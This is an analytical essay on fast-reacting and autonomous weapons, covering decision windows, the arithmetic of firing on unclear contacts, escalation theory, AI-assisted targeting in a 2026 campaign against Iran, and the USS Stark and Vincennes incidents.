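# Weapons that react in seconds: pre-emption and accidental escalation

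## Weapons that react in seconds and the ways a clash can grow

Some weapons have to respond to an attack faster than a person can decide what to do. Warships have carried such guns since 1980, and armies now use similar machines against rockets, shells and small drones. A computer detects the target and aims the weapon, and in some settings it also fires. Strategists disagree about whether these weapons make armed forces more likely to shoot first, or let small incidents turn into larger fights.

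On the night of 30 January 2024 the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia that controls about a third of Yemen, fired a cruise missile that came within about a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. American ships had stopped dozens of earlier attacks, probably with interceptor missiles that have a range of eight miles or more. This time the Gravely used its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* cites an estimate by Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, that the missile was flying at roughly 600 miles an hour and was about four seconds from the ship when a burst of two or three seconds destroyed it. A senior defence official confirmed the close call to Navy Times but declined to explain why the ship had not used a longer-range weapon (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical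 mile of USS Gravely*, 2024).

The next day, about a hundred miles away, a CBS television crew boarded another destroyer, USS Mason. Its captain, Commander Justin Smith, told them the ship could detect a ballistic missile one to two minutes out, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. When the interviewer said that sounded short, Smith agreed and said his crew was ready for it, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*.

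Both ships were shooting at things already flying toward them, in a fight that everyone knew had started. If the same crews were in a tense strait in peacetime, with an unidentified contact approaching, there would be two worries. A captain, or the captain's government, might shoot first because waiting looks too dangerous, and weapons that respond by themselves could enlarge a clash that nobody wanted.

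### Who or what decides to fire

Much of the debate borrows its terms from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 text, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Because an autonomous weapon must be able to select its own targets, a missile that steers itself to a ship the pilot selected is only semi-autonomous.

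The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement. The primer uses "autonomous" mainly for unsupervised weapons, whereas the directive's wording also covers supervised ones. The wider usage is better for questions about time because it includes weapons whose supervisors may have too little time to intervene. A sailor with four seconds to act is formally on the loop, but it remains to be determined whether the sailor could stop the weapon in that time.

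In the wider sense of the term, autonomous weapons are old. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and check whether it has hit them, all by itself. The Navy first installed one in 1980, aboard USS Coral Sea. In practice, human control depends on the weapon's setting. In automatic mode, a defensive weapon fires on whatever meets its criteria, such as speed and heading, unless a person stops it, while in a more restrictive setting it fires only when someone gives the order.

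Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, would call such a gun automatic and reserve "autonomous" for more ambitious systems. The distinction has some merit. The older defences sit on a ship or a trailer, repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, and fire at inanimate objects. The machines that worry Altmann and Sauer would operate for long periods in open, disorderly surroundings and attack vehicles with people inside. By their definition, autonomous weapons were not yet operational in 2017, although by the Pentagon's they had been at sea since 1980.

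Altmann and Sauer admit that the boundary is blurred, and give the example of a defence that automatically targets the source of incoming fire. Shooting down a mortar shell need not hurt anybody on the other side, but firing back at the mortar may kill its crew, and the mortar may be across a border. The same radar track can support either action, so a change of software or orders could turn a defensive system into one that attacks.

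Policy matters as much as hardware here. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are capable of full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. That policy is easy to misdescribe. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had pointed out before the 2023 revision that "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains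 that this can mean a broad decision about when, where and why to use the weapon, without a person operating it manually.

The wording may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. There is no internationally agreed definition.

### The main families

Air defences on ships and on land, such as Phalanx, use guns or interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming aircraft, missiles, rockets and shells. Vehicle protection systems work at much shorter range, detecting an anti-tank rocket or missile in flight and trying to destroy it just before it hits the tank. Counter-drone guns and interceptors target small, cheap aircraft that may arrive in large numbers. Automatic cyber response programs block or disrupt an intruder on a network before an operator has looked at the alert.

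Unlike the other weapons, cyber weapons are exempt from the American directive. Officials have also been most relaxed about delegating cyber decisions to machines. Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would hand authority to machines only for things faster than human reaction, and gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples. Altmann and Sauer also cite his admission that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate. Taken literally, Work's rule is less reassuring than it seems, because a missile four seconds from a ship's hull is also too fast for most human reactions that involve thought.

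Armed forces are buying more of this equipment. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the United States is also setting up a command to field affordable unmanned forces in large numbers, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027. People still steer many unmanned vehicles, so the new command is better evidence that unmanned forces are growing than that machines are choosing their own targets.

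### How a fight gets bigger

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant line. Strategists call it vertical escalation when the fighting becomes more intense, through new weapons or new kinds of target, and horizontal escalation when it spreads to new places or draws in new participants.

An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes how one clash escalated. On 10 February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israeli defences shot it down. Israel then struck the airbase the drone had come from. During those strikes, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel hit Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange ended only after Russia intervened. The essay argues that leaders are tempted to take risks with unmanned aircraft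 that they would not take with a pilot on board. That may be right, but it relies on a guess about what Iran was thinking. Either way, Israel's leaders, not an automatic system, made the decision to bomb the base in retaliation for the drone.

Escalation is partly a matter of perception, so the two sides in a fight can disagree about whether it has happened. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Something similar may apply in the Red Sea. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, told CBS that he did not think American strikes on Houthi launch sites risked escalation, because they hit only "those platforms that are targeting us", according to Rev's transcript. The Houthis may not have seen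 it that way, and they kept firing.

Much escalation is deliberate. In May 2026 Iran attacked three American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and small boats. The United States struck launch sites and command posts in reply but insisted that it did not seek escalation, according to Defense News' *US and Iran exchange fire*. In September ballistic missiles flew toward two more American warships and missed. US forces responded by disabling two Iranian oil tankers and destroying a third, the US military's Middle East headquarters announced (CENTCOM 2026). Striking tankers instead of launch sites required a decision, and a faster or slower gun on the destroyers would not obviously have changed that decision.

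Fast weapons matter more for unplanned escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken shot. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. Inadvertent escalation starts with an intentional act that provokes the other side more than the side taking it expected. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove deep into North Korea after American leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years.

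Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, applies this distinction to autonomous weapons. The distinction matters because better engineering and stricter firing rules make accidents rarer but would not have helped in Korea, where Washington needed a better idea of what Beijing would tolerate. An autonomous weapon could cause either kind of trouble. If a battery mistakes an airliner for a missile and fires, that is an accident. If a commander switches the battery to automatic mode as a precaution and a watching rival takes this for the last step before an attack, the crisis gets worse even though everything has worked as designed. Sacks even suggests that a force might make the switch openly to show resolve. This helps only if the other side reads the signal as intended.

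Real cases of escalation tend to involve both error and deliberate choice. On 4 August 1964, the crews of two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin mistakenly believed they were under attack and spent hours defending themselves. The US government then ordered air strikes on North Vietnam.

Sceptics focus on that second stage, where a government decides how to treat an incident. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane over Cuba in 1962, and Iran's large drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 did not start a full-scale war. This is a serious objection to the claim that one mistaken shot would lead straight to war. It is less reassuring about smaller clashes, which can kill many people without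 becoming wars. The leaders in these examples also had time to hold back. Two automatic forces might escalate too fast to leave that time, in what some writers call a flash war, but that is a separate and so far hypothetical problem.

### Striking first

Pre-emption means striking first because an attack seems imminent, while a preventive attack is aimed at a more distant threat. If a crew ashore is raising a launcher toward a passing ship, destroying the launcher is pre-emption, and the ship's captain may have only seconds to decide. Bombing a missile depot because the other side will have better missiles next year is preventive, and a government can plan that raid for months. Shooting down a missile in flight is neither, because the other side has already fired.

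Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted. The idea comes from nuclear planning. Altmann and Sauer quote a 1985 definition from the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress. Under that definition, a weapon is destabilising if in a crisis it would add "significant incentives to initiate a nuclear attack", above all an attack launched before there is time to gather reliable information and weigh the options. The same reasoning applies to conventional forces. One aim of the treaty that limited them in Europe after the Cold War was to eliminate the capability for surprise attack.

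A fast weapon can make a crisis either more stable or less stable. A gun that reliably stops incoming missiles makes a surprise attack on a ship less rewarding, which should calm the crisis. A weapon that can destroy the other side's launchers within minutes gives its owner a reason to strike first and the other side a reason to fire before losing them. A modern destroyer carries both kinds of weapon, so its effect on a crisis depends on what each side could destroy and how quickly.

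The best place to start in judging a particular weapon is therefore the number of seconds available, because without that figure nobody can tell whether a person could have intervened. The figure also affects when a crew should fire at a contact it cannot identify, and then whether speed gives a government reason to strike first. The next questions are how two automatic forces interact, and then how each government might interpret and respond to a shot that nobody intended. Much of this is prediction, so war games and experiments have to test it before anyone relies on it. Limits come last, first those a force sets on its own weapons and then those it agrees with an adversary, because their value depends on which dangers turn out to be real.

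## Working out how many seconds there are to decide

The decision window runs from when a crew has a usable track of a contact to the last moment when firing will still protect the crew. It can be much shorter than the warning time, which is why Commander Smith had only seconds to decide about a missile he could detect a minute or more away. Tracking the missile and leaving an interceptor enough time to reach it presumably took up the rest of the warning time. According to CBS News, crews have to decide in those seconds whether to engage and with which weapon.

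### From detection to the last useful shot

The calculation begins with the distance at which the defender first detects the weapon. For a missile skimming the sea, the curve of the Earth usually sets that distance, however powerful the radar. The horizon seen from a height h lies at a distance of roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With the height in metres and the distance in kilometres, the formula becomes 4.12 × √h. The missile has a height too, so the two distances add up:

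radar horizon (km) ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

An antenna 20 m above the water can therefore see a missile flying at 5 m from about 27.6 km.

The radar then needs time to turn a few echoes into a track, meaning a course and speed good enough to aim at. Suppose this takes 10 seconds. The remaining deductions work backward from the ship. Fragments of a missile that breaks up very close may still hit the hull, so suppose the interception has to happen at least 3 km away. An interceptor flying at 900 m/s needs 3.3 seconds to get there and has to leave that much earlier. So:

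window = (detection range − safe distance) ÷ missile speed − tracking time − safe distance ÷ interceptor speed

A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 82 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 3 km line, which leaves a window of 69 seconds to decide. At 900 m/s it takes 27 seconds, which leaves 14. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the window to a fifth because the tracking time and the interceptor's flight time stay the same.

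The time a crew spends identifying a contact comes out of the time it has to decide. If identification takes 20 seconds, the crew has 49 seconds left against the slower missile and none against the faster one.

A crew may also want time to see whether the first interceptor misses and, if it does, launch a second that still meets the missile at 3 km. The first interception then has to happen further out. If judging the first shot takes 5 seconds, the first interceptor must meet the slower missile at 5.5 km and the faster one at 10.5 km, and it takes longer to get there. The window against the slower missile falls to 58 seconds. There is no window against the faster one, because the ship would have to fire nearly three seconds before it had a track. Launching two interceptors together avoids the wait, but the US Navy's Standard missiles can cost as much as $4 million each, and a ship carries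 a limited number.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One shot, missile seen at 27.6 km | 69 s | 14 s |
| Time kept for a second shot | 58 s | none |
| One shot, missile seen at 15 km | 27 s | 0 s |

The last row shows how much the decision time depends on detection. A ship on its own can detect the missile no farther away than the horizon, and waves or jamming may hide a small missile until it is much closer. For a radar aircraft at 3,000 m, the horizon for the same missile is about 235 km away. If the aircraft can pick out the missile at that range and pass the track to the ship, the ship has about four minutes even against the faster missile. Estimates of the window should therefore be based on what the whole force can detect, since one ship's radar may give far too low a figure.

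Commanders also make important decisions in advance, when they write firing rules or choose a weapon's mode, and counting seconds misses these. But an advance decision covers a class of contacts, such as anything low and fast that is heading for the ship. The window determines whether anyone has time to check if a particular contact belongs in that class.

### How much time different weapons leave

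The missile that nearly hit USS Gravely resembled the slower one in the example. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 m/s. American destroyers had usually stopped these missiles eight miles away, which is 42 seconds from the ship at that speed. At one mile, a missile is about five seconds away, close to Carl Schuster's estimate of four. The radar in the example would first have detected it 90 seconds before impact.

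The famous four seconds were therefore the time left at the last layer of defence, not how long the crew had to decide.

At the last layer of defence, nobody has time to approve a shot. If a sailor had taken five seconds to authorise the burst, the missile would have flown another 1.5 km, and the gun would have destroyed it about 100 m from the ship, if at all. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, says this is why crews can set the Phalanx to fire automatically. He argues that when events happen faster than humans can react, a supervisor becomes "at best irrelevant and at worst dangerous". That is fair for the gun but too sweeping for the ship as a whole, because the crew may have had more than a minute to use other weapons.

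The table below compares other cases. Where it gives assumptions, the numbers are round ones chosen to show the scale.

| Threat | Time available | Left for deciding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank rocket, stopped at the vehicle | 0.5 s of flight | none | Assumption: fired from 150 m at 300 m/s |
| Cruise missile, stopped by a ship's gun | about 5 s from impact at one mile | none for approving a burst | Speed and distance from Tollast |
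| Short-range rocket | 20 s of flight | 8 s | Assumption: 5 s to track, 5 s of interceptor flight, 2 s of margin |
| Ballistic missile fired at a ship | 1 to 2 minutes | 9 to 15 s | Smith's account in Rev |
| Long-range missile, stopped while its engines burn | 3 minutes | 15 s | Assumption: 45 s to detect and track, 2 minutes of interceptor flight |
| Slow drone | 200 s | 127 s | Assumption: 50 m/s, seen at 10 km, otherwise as for the ship |
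| Nuclear missiles, when the decision is whether to retaliate | 10 to 30 minutes | some minutes | Altmann and Sauer |

Two of these cases are easy to misjudge. A long-range missile may fly for half an hour, but a defence designed to hit it during launch must do so before its engines burn out. The operators could have as little time to decide as a destroyer captain, while the missile is still far from any target and they have less idea of where it is going. A slow drone leaves plenty of time on its own, but if twenty arrive together, a single operator with 127 seconds has about six seconds for each.

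### Speed that commanders choose

In all these cases, armed forces have to decide before an incoming weapon arrives. They also hurry when no weapon is coming, and a simple way to tell the difference is to ask what harm another minute, or another day, of checking would do.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Two days later General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The transcript, in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), also shows how long the preparations took. Caine described "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against those targets. President Trump gave the final order, with the words "No aborts," more than nine and a half hours before the first strike. B-2 bombers flew 37-hour round trips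 from the United States.

The planners used the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that brings intelligence from many sensors onto one map, flags possible targets and suggests weapons for them. The Washington Post reported that Maven helped with real-time targeting and with ranking the targets, in an account relayed by The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The first day's total was ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

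Most of the saving is in staff work. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS also quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the steps in the process. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. Specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the units' orders. Maven shortens some of these steps. Admiral Cooper, by then head of US forces in the Middle East, said AI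 could do hours or days of work in seconds. US policy still required people to select every target, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared many of the strikes long before, so this average doesn't show how long anyone had to review a target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, described the reviewers' windows as "exceedingly small" in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), but gave no figure.

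The later totals suggest that the opening pace was a choice. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts about 6,000 targets in 13 days, and O'Connor gives 13,000 after a month. Both figures work out to a little over 400 a day after the first day, less than half the opening rate. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that few targets were left on the list.

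One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Defense One gives a total of 175. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once been part of the military base next door. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

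Defense One concludes that targeting had become too fast for the checks on it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from a Washington hearing in September. The facts support a narrower conclusion. The error was about ten years old, so a slower campaign that relied on the same records could have hit the same school. But because a school cannot move or fire, no weapon's flight time stopped anyone from comparing the record with a recent photograph. The volume of targets probably made that comparison less likely.

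Commanders did have reasons to hurry, since they wanted surprise and Iran could move or fire its mobile missile launchers once the strikes began. A launcher preparing to fire sets a real deadline, whereas a headquarters building usually does not. A single campaign contains both kinds of target, so the test has to be applied to each target separately. The speed an attacker chooses can also force the defender to hurry. Iranian commanders had to react at a pace set by Washington while cyber and space operations disrupted their communications.

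### Autonomy without a radio link

Some weapons choose their own targets for reasons that have little to do with the need to react within seconds. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that no person picked its final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from the original report in The New York Times.

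The drone carried a video camera but no antenna for an operator to steer it by. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It contained a small Nvidia computer, costing a few hundred dollars, that stored images of the terrain along the route. Experts who read the drone's code said they could tell from it what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. They think an operator programmed it to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station, where it selected something to hit, such as a propane tank.

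Earlier systems with machine vision mostly locked onto a target that an operator had chosen. If the investigators are right, the Molniya selected its own target and so meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the destination. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first of their kind that Ukraine has documented.

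The people who examined the wreckage belong to one side of the war, which is a reason for some caution. New York Times reporters saw two similar drones and photographed the computer in each, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end. It is less certain what the software was aiming at, because that depends on the experts' reading of the code.

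Speed does not explain this design. A drone flying 30 km at 30 m/s is in the air for almost 17 minutes, so an operator with a working link would have ample time to look at a gas station and notice people there. Jamming is the most likely reason for leaving the operator out, since a drone with no radio link has no link to jam. But the wreckage is not enough to establish the motive, because radio silence also makes a drone harder to detect, and drones that need no pilot are easier to launch in large numbers.

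Altmann and Sauer anticipated part of this in 2017. They wrote that removing a weapon's link to its operator protects it against disruption and hijacking, and removes the delay between the operator's command and the weapon's response. Leys adds that fleets of unmanned vehicles could overload both the radio channels and the human operators. The conditions that favour removing the link are likely to spread. Harper (2026) reports in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* that Caine has told US forces to assume that autonomous systems will hunt them and that enemies will jam them "across the spectrum".

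The Zaporizhzhia drone had no link to an operator, so nobody could stop it after launch. A radio that survives jamming or a tighter limit on what the drone could attack would have made a difference, but a longer flight would not.

### Checking "machine speed" against flight times

More broadly, Leys calls autonomy both a cause and an effect of the increasing speed of warfare, and Altmann and Sauer expect speed to decide fights between unmanned systems in the air, at sea and on land. If that is right, people will lose their place in every kind of combat, because any side that keeps them will react too slowly.

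Better software does not shorten a weapon's travel time, though. If a computer cut the planning of a bomber strike from 24 hours to one minute, a B-2 on a 37-hour round trip would still need about 18 hours to arrive. The total would fall from about 42 hours to about 18, and faster planning could not reduce it much further.

How much a force gains by removing the human operator depends on how long its weapons take to reach the target. If two armed robots face each other at 300 m and a bullet flies at 900 m/s, the bullet arrives in a third of a second. An operator who takes one second to approve the shot accounts for three quarters of the total time, so removing the operator gives a large advantage. A cruise missile fired from 100 km at 300 m/s takes more than five and a half minutes, so the same second of approval is about 0.3 percent of the total. The speed argument for removing the operator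 therefore applies to close-range gunfights, lasers, jamming and attacks on computer networks, where the effect follows the decision almost immediately. It also applies to the last layer of missile defence, but not to most long-range strikes.

The case for reacting in seconds is weakest for nuclear retaliation. If warheads are 10 to 30 minutes away, the defender has time to think for five minutes, during which a second set of sensors may show that the alarm was false. Waiting harms a government only if the delay would leave it unable to retaliate, so the pressure to decide quickly depends on how well its forces can survive a first strike.

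Faster missiles will reduce some of these times, and so will shorter distances, which commanders partly control when they choose where to sail. A ship patrolling 15 km off a hostile coast has no time to decide how to respond to a 900 m/s missile fired from the shore, because the missile starts inside the radar horizon. A ship that stays 28 km out has 14 seconds.

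## Deciding whether to fire on an unclear contact

A crew may have only seconds to decide whether to fire on a contact that keeps closing and does not answer the radio. The contact may be an attacker or an airliner with a busy pilot. If the crew does not fire on an attacker, its own people may die. If it fires on something harmless, it kills other people and may start a fight. Unless the crew learns more about the contact, it can reduce the risk of one mistake only by increasing the risk of the other.

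### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the contact is attacking, M the cost of a missed attack and F the cost of a wrong shot. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × M, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Firing is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

fire when p > F ÷ (F + M)

A crew that considers losing its ship 20 times as bad as a wrong shot should therefore fire when the probability that the contact is hostile is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 percent. By the crew's own values, firing is sensible even when it is 95 percent sure that the contact is harmless.

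People often misjudge p, the probability that a contact is an attack, because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 contact in 1,000 is an attack, and a warning system flags 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless contacts. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are attacks, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged contacts, or about 9 percent, are therefore attacks. A sailor who has heard that the system is "99 percent accurate" could easily assume that a flagged contact is almost certainly an attack.

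Nine percent is still above the crew's 4.8 percent threshold, so the crew fires and hits about ten harmless contacts for every attacker. If longer observation cuts the false-flag rate to 0.1 percent, the system flags about 100 harmless contacts along with the 99 attackers, and the probability that a flagged contact is an attacker rises to about 50 percent. The crew still fires at every flagged contact, but it spares about 900 harmless ones. If a faster missile or a shorter detection range takes away those extra seconds, the crew fires at those 900 too, even though its values haven't changed.

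Waiting also carries a risk, because a later interceptor may be less likely to work. In this example, a flagged contact is harmless 91 percent of the time, and the longer look clears nine in ten of the harmless contacts, which reduces the expected loss by 0.82F. If waiting lowers the chance of stopping a real attack by d, it adds an expected loss of 0.09 × 20F × d, or 1.8F × d. Waiting is therefore better until d reaches about 45 percentage points. Even a crew that values its ship very highly should normally use most of its window, provided that watching longer does distinguish attackers from harmless contacts.

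The ratio of 20 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The two naval disasters described below killed 37 sailors on a ship that held fire and 290 people on an airliner. Counting only those deaths, the threshold would be 290 ÷ 327, or 89 percent. The sinking of a cruiser could kill hundreds, which would make the threshold much lower. No captain can do this arithmetic in action, and nobody has good figures for p, so the formula is more useful to the people who write firing rules in advance. It also applies to steps short of firing, such as calling the captain or switching on a defensive gun. These do almost no harm if the contact is harmless, so a crew should take them at a far lower probability than it would need to fire.

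### Hostile acts, hostile intent and imminence

Armed forces settle part of this trade-off in their rules of engagement, the orders on when a unit may use force. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the American rules for the Persian Gulf that year. A ship had to positively identify an aircraft before engaging it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or showed hostile intent (signs that it was about to attack). A captain could therefore fire on an unidentified aircraft because of how it behaved.

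Such rules rest on the law of self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about how far this allows them to act before they are hit. Those that accept earlier action often cite a formula US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in 1841, after British forces had destroyed the American steamer Caroline. It required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force used must also be necessary and proportionate.

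Fast weapons make it easy to meet the part of Webster's test that requires there to be no time to deliberate. A captain with 14 seconds has hardly any, whatever the contact turns out to be. But the captain still needs separate grounds for believing that anyone is attacking, because having little time is not evidence of an attack.

Warnings are supposed to supply those grounds. Under the 1988 orders, a ship that got no reply by radio was to try other warnings, such as locking on with its fire-control radar, firing flares, training its guns or firing warning shots. If the contact kept closing and the captain judged an attack imminent, he had both a right and a responsibility to act. These warnings help only if a harmless pilot would notice them and respond, and airliners normally cannot detect a radar lock. Responding could also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988 a British Airways flight followed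 an American warship's instruction to turn and almost immediately had a near miss with another civilian aircraft.

One supplementary order warned that a suicide attack, the most serious threat, would probably come from a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment. Taken literally, this means that normal behaviour no longer counts in a contact's favour, so a crew could watch an airliner fly normally for an hour without becoming any less suspicious of it.

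### The ship that held its fire

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the Gulf. Iraqi jets regularly attacked shipping there, but Iraq was not at war with the United States. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry, which the US Navy (2018) released with the inquiry's opinions blacked out, records the times of that evening's events.

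At about 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, learned that an Iraqi aircraft was flying south. He told the officer in charge of the operations room to watch it closely, and at about 20:57 he went to his cabin. The ship's own radar picked up the jet, a Mirage, at 21:01. At 21:03, when it was 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked permission to send a radio warning. The officer replied, "No, wait."

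At 21:05 the Mirage turned toward the Stark from 32.5 miles, and nobody in the operations room noticed. The plane launched an Exocet missile at 21:07. The officer saw the change of course at about the same time and sent for the captain, who was not on the bridge and did not answer in his cabin. The ship sent its first radio warning at 21:08, the same minute the pilot launched a second missile. Both missiles hit the ship at about 21:09, killing 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

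The crew had tracked the jet for six minutes before the first launch, so a lack of time does not explain the outcome. The officer gave little thought to the possibility of an attack. Staff briefers had said that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, but had also warned that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger.

A low estimate of p was a reason not to shoot down the Mirage at 43 miles, but not a reason to skip easy precautions. The ship's Phalanx gun stayed in standby throughout, and its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50. Nobody locked a fire-control radar onto the aircraft until the missiles were seconds from impact. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the ship's weapons could have defended it "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit".

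### From the Stark to the Vincennes

Before the attack on the Stark, its crew had the authority to defend itself. Its orders included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," which was also in the orders of 1988. The emphasis changed after the attack. Commanders in the Gulf received revised rules that clarified their authority to act on hostile intent, and their superiors stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. In a new notice, pilots were asked to monitor the distress frequencies and warned that aircraft that did not answer could be at risk.

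Captains could also see that the Navy had let Brindel and his weapons officer on the Stark resign without courts-martial, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The disaster led captains to give more weight to M, which lowers the threshold probability at which they fire. The later inquiry listed the Stark among the main reasons for the decision to shoot at Iran Air flight 655.

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, under Captain Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. These are the main events in local time, from the US Department of Defense inquiry:

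| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | The airliner takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also use, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detects it, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", as orders require for every track from Iran. |
| 10:19 | 40 | The ship begins radio warnings. |
| 10:20 | 34 | An operator sees a military transponder code and reports a possible F-14 fighter. One of the ship's guns jams. |
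| 10:21 | 28 | The ship tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him. |
| 10:22 | 20 | Rogers holds fire, partly because the ship has detected no fighter radar. |
| 10:23 | 16 | Toward the end of this minute, Rogers begins to hear that the aircraft is descending. |
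| 10:24:05 | about 11 | Rogers turns the firing key. |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | The first of two missiles hits the airliner. All 290 people aboard die. |

Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. For much of that time he was dealing with the gunboats. The ship made a hard turn at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the operations room. He also believed his defences became less effective once an attacker was within ten miles.

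The inquiry's figures give a rough idea of p. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Although most were military, the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February, which suggests that none of the 150 attacked. When an event has not happened in 150 tries, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at 3 ÷ 150, or 2 percent. That is below the 4.8 percent threshold even for a crew that considers losing its ship 20 times as bad as a wrong shot.

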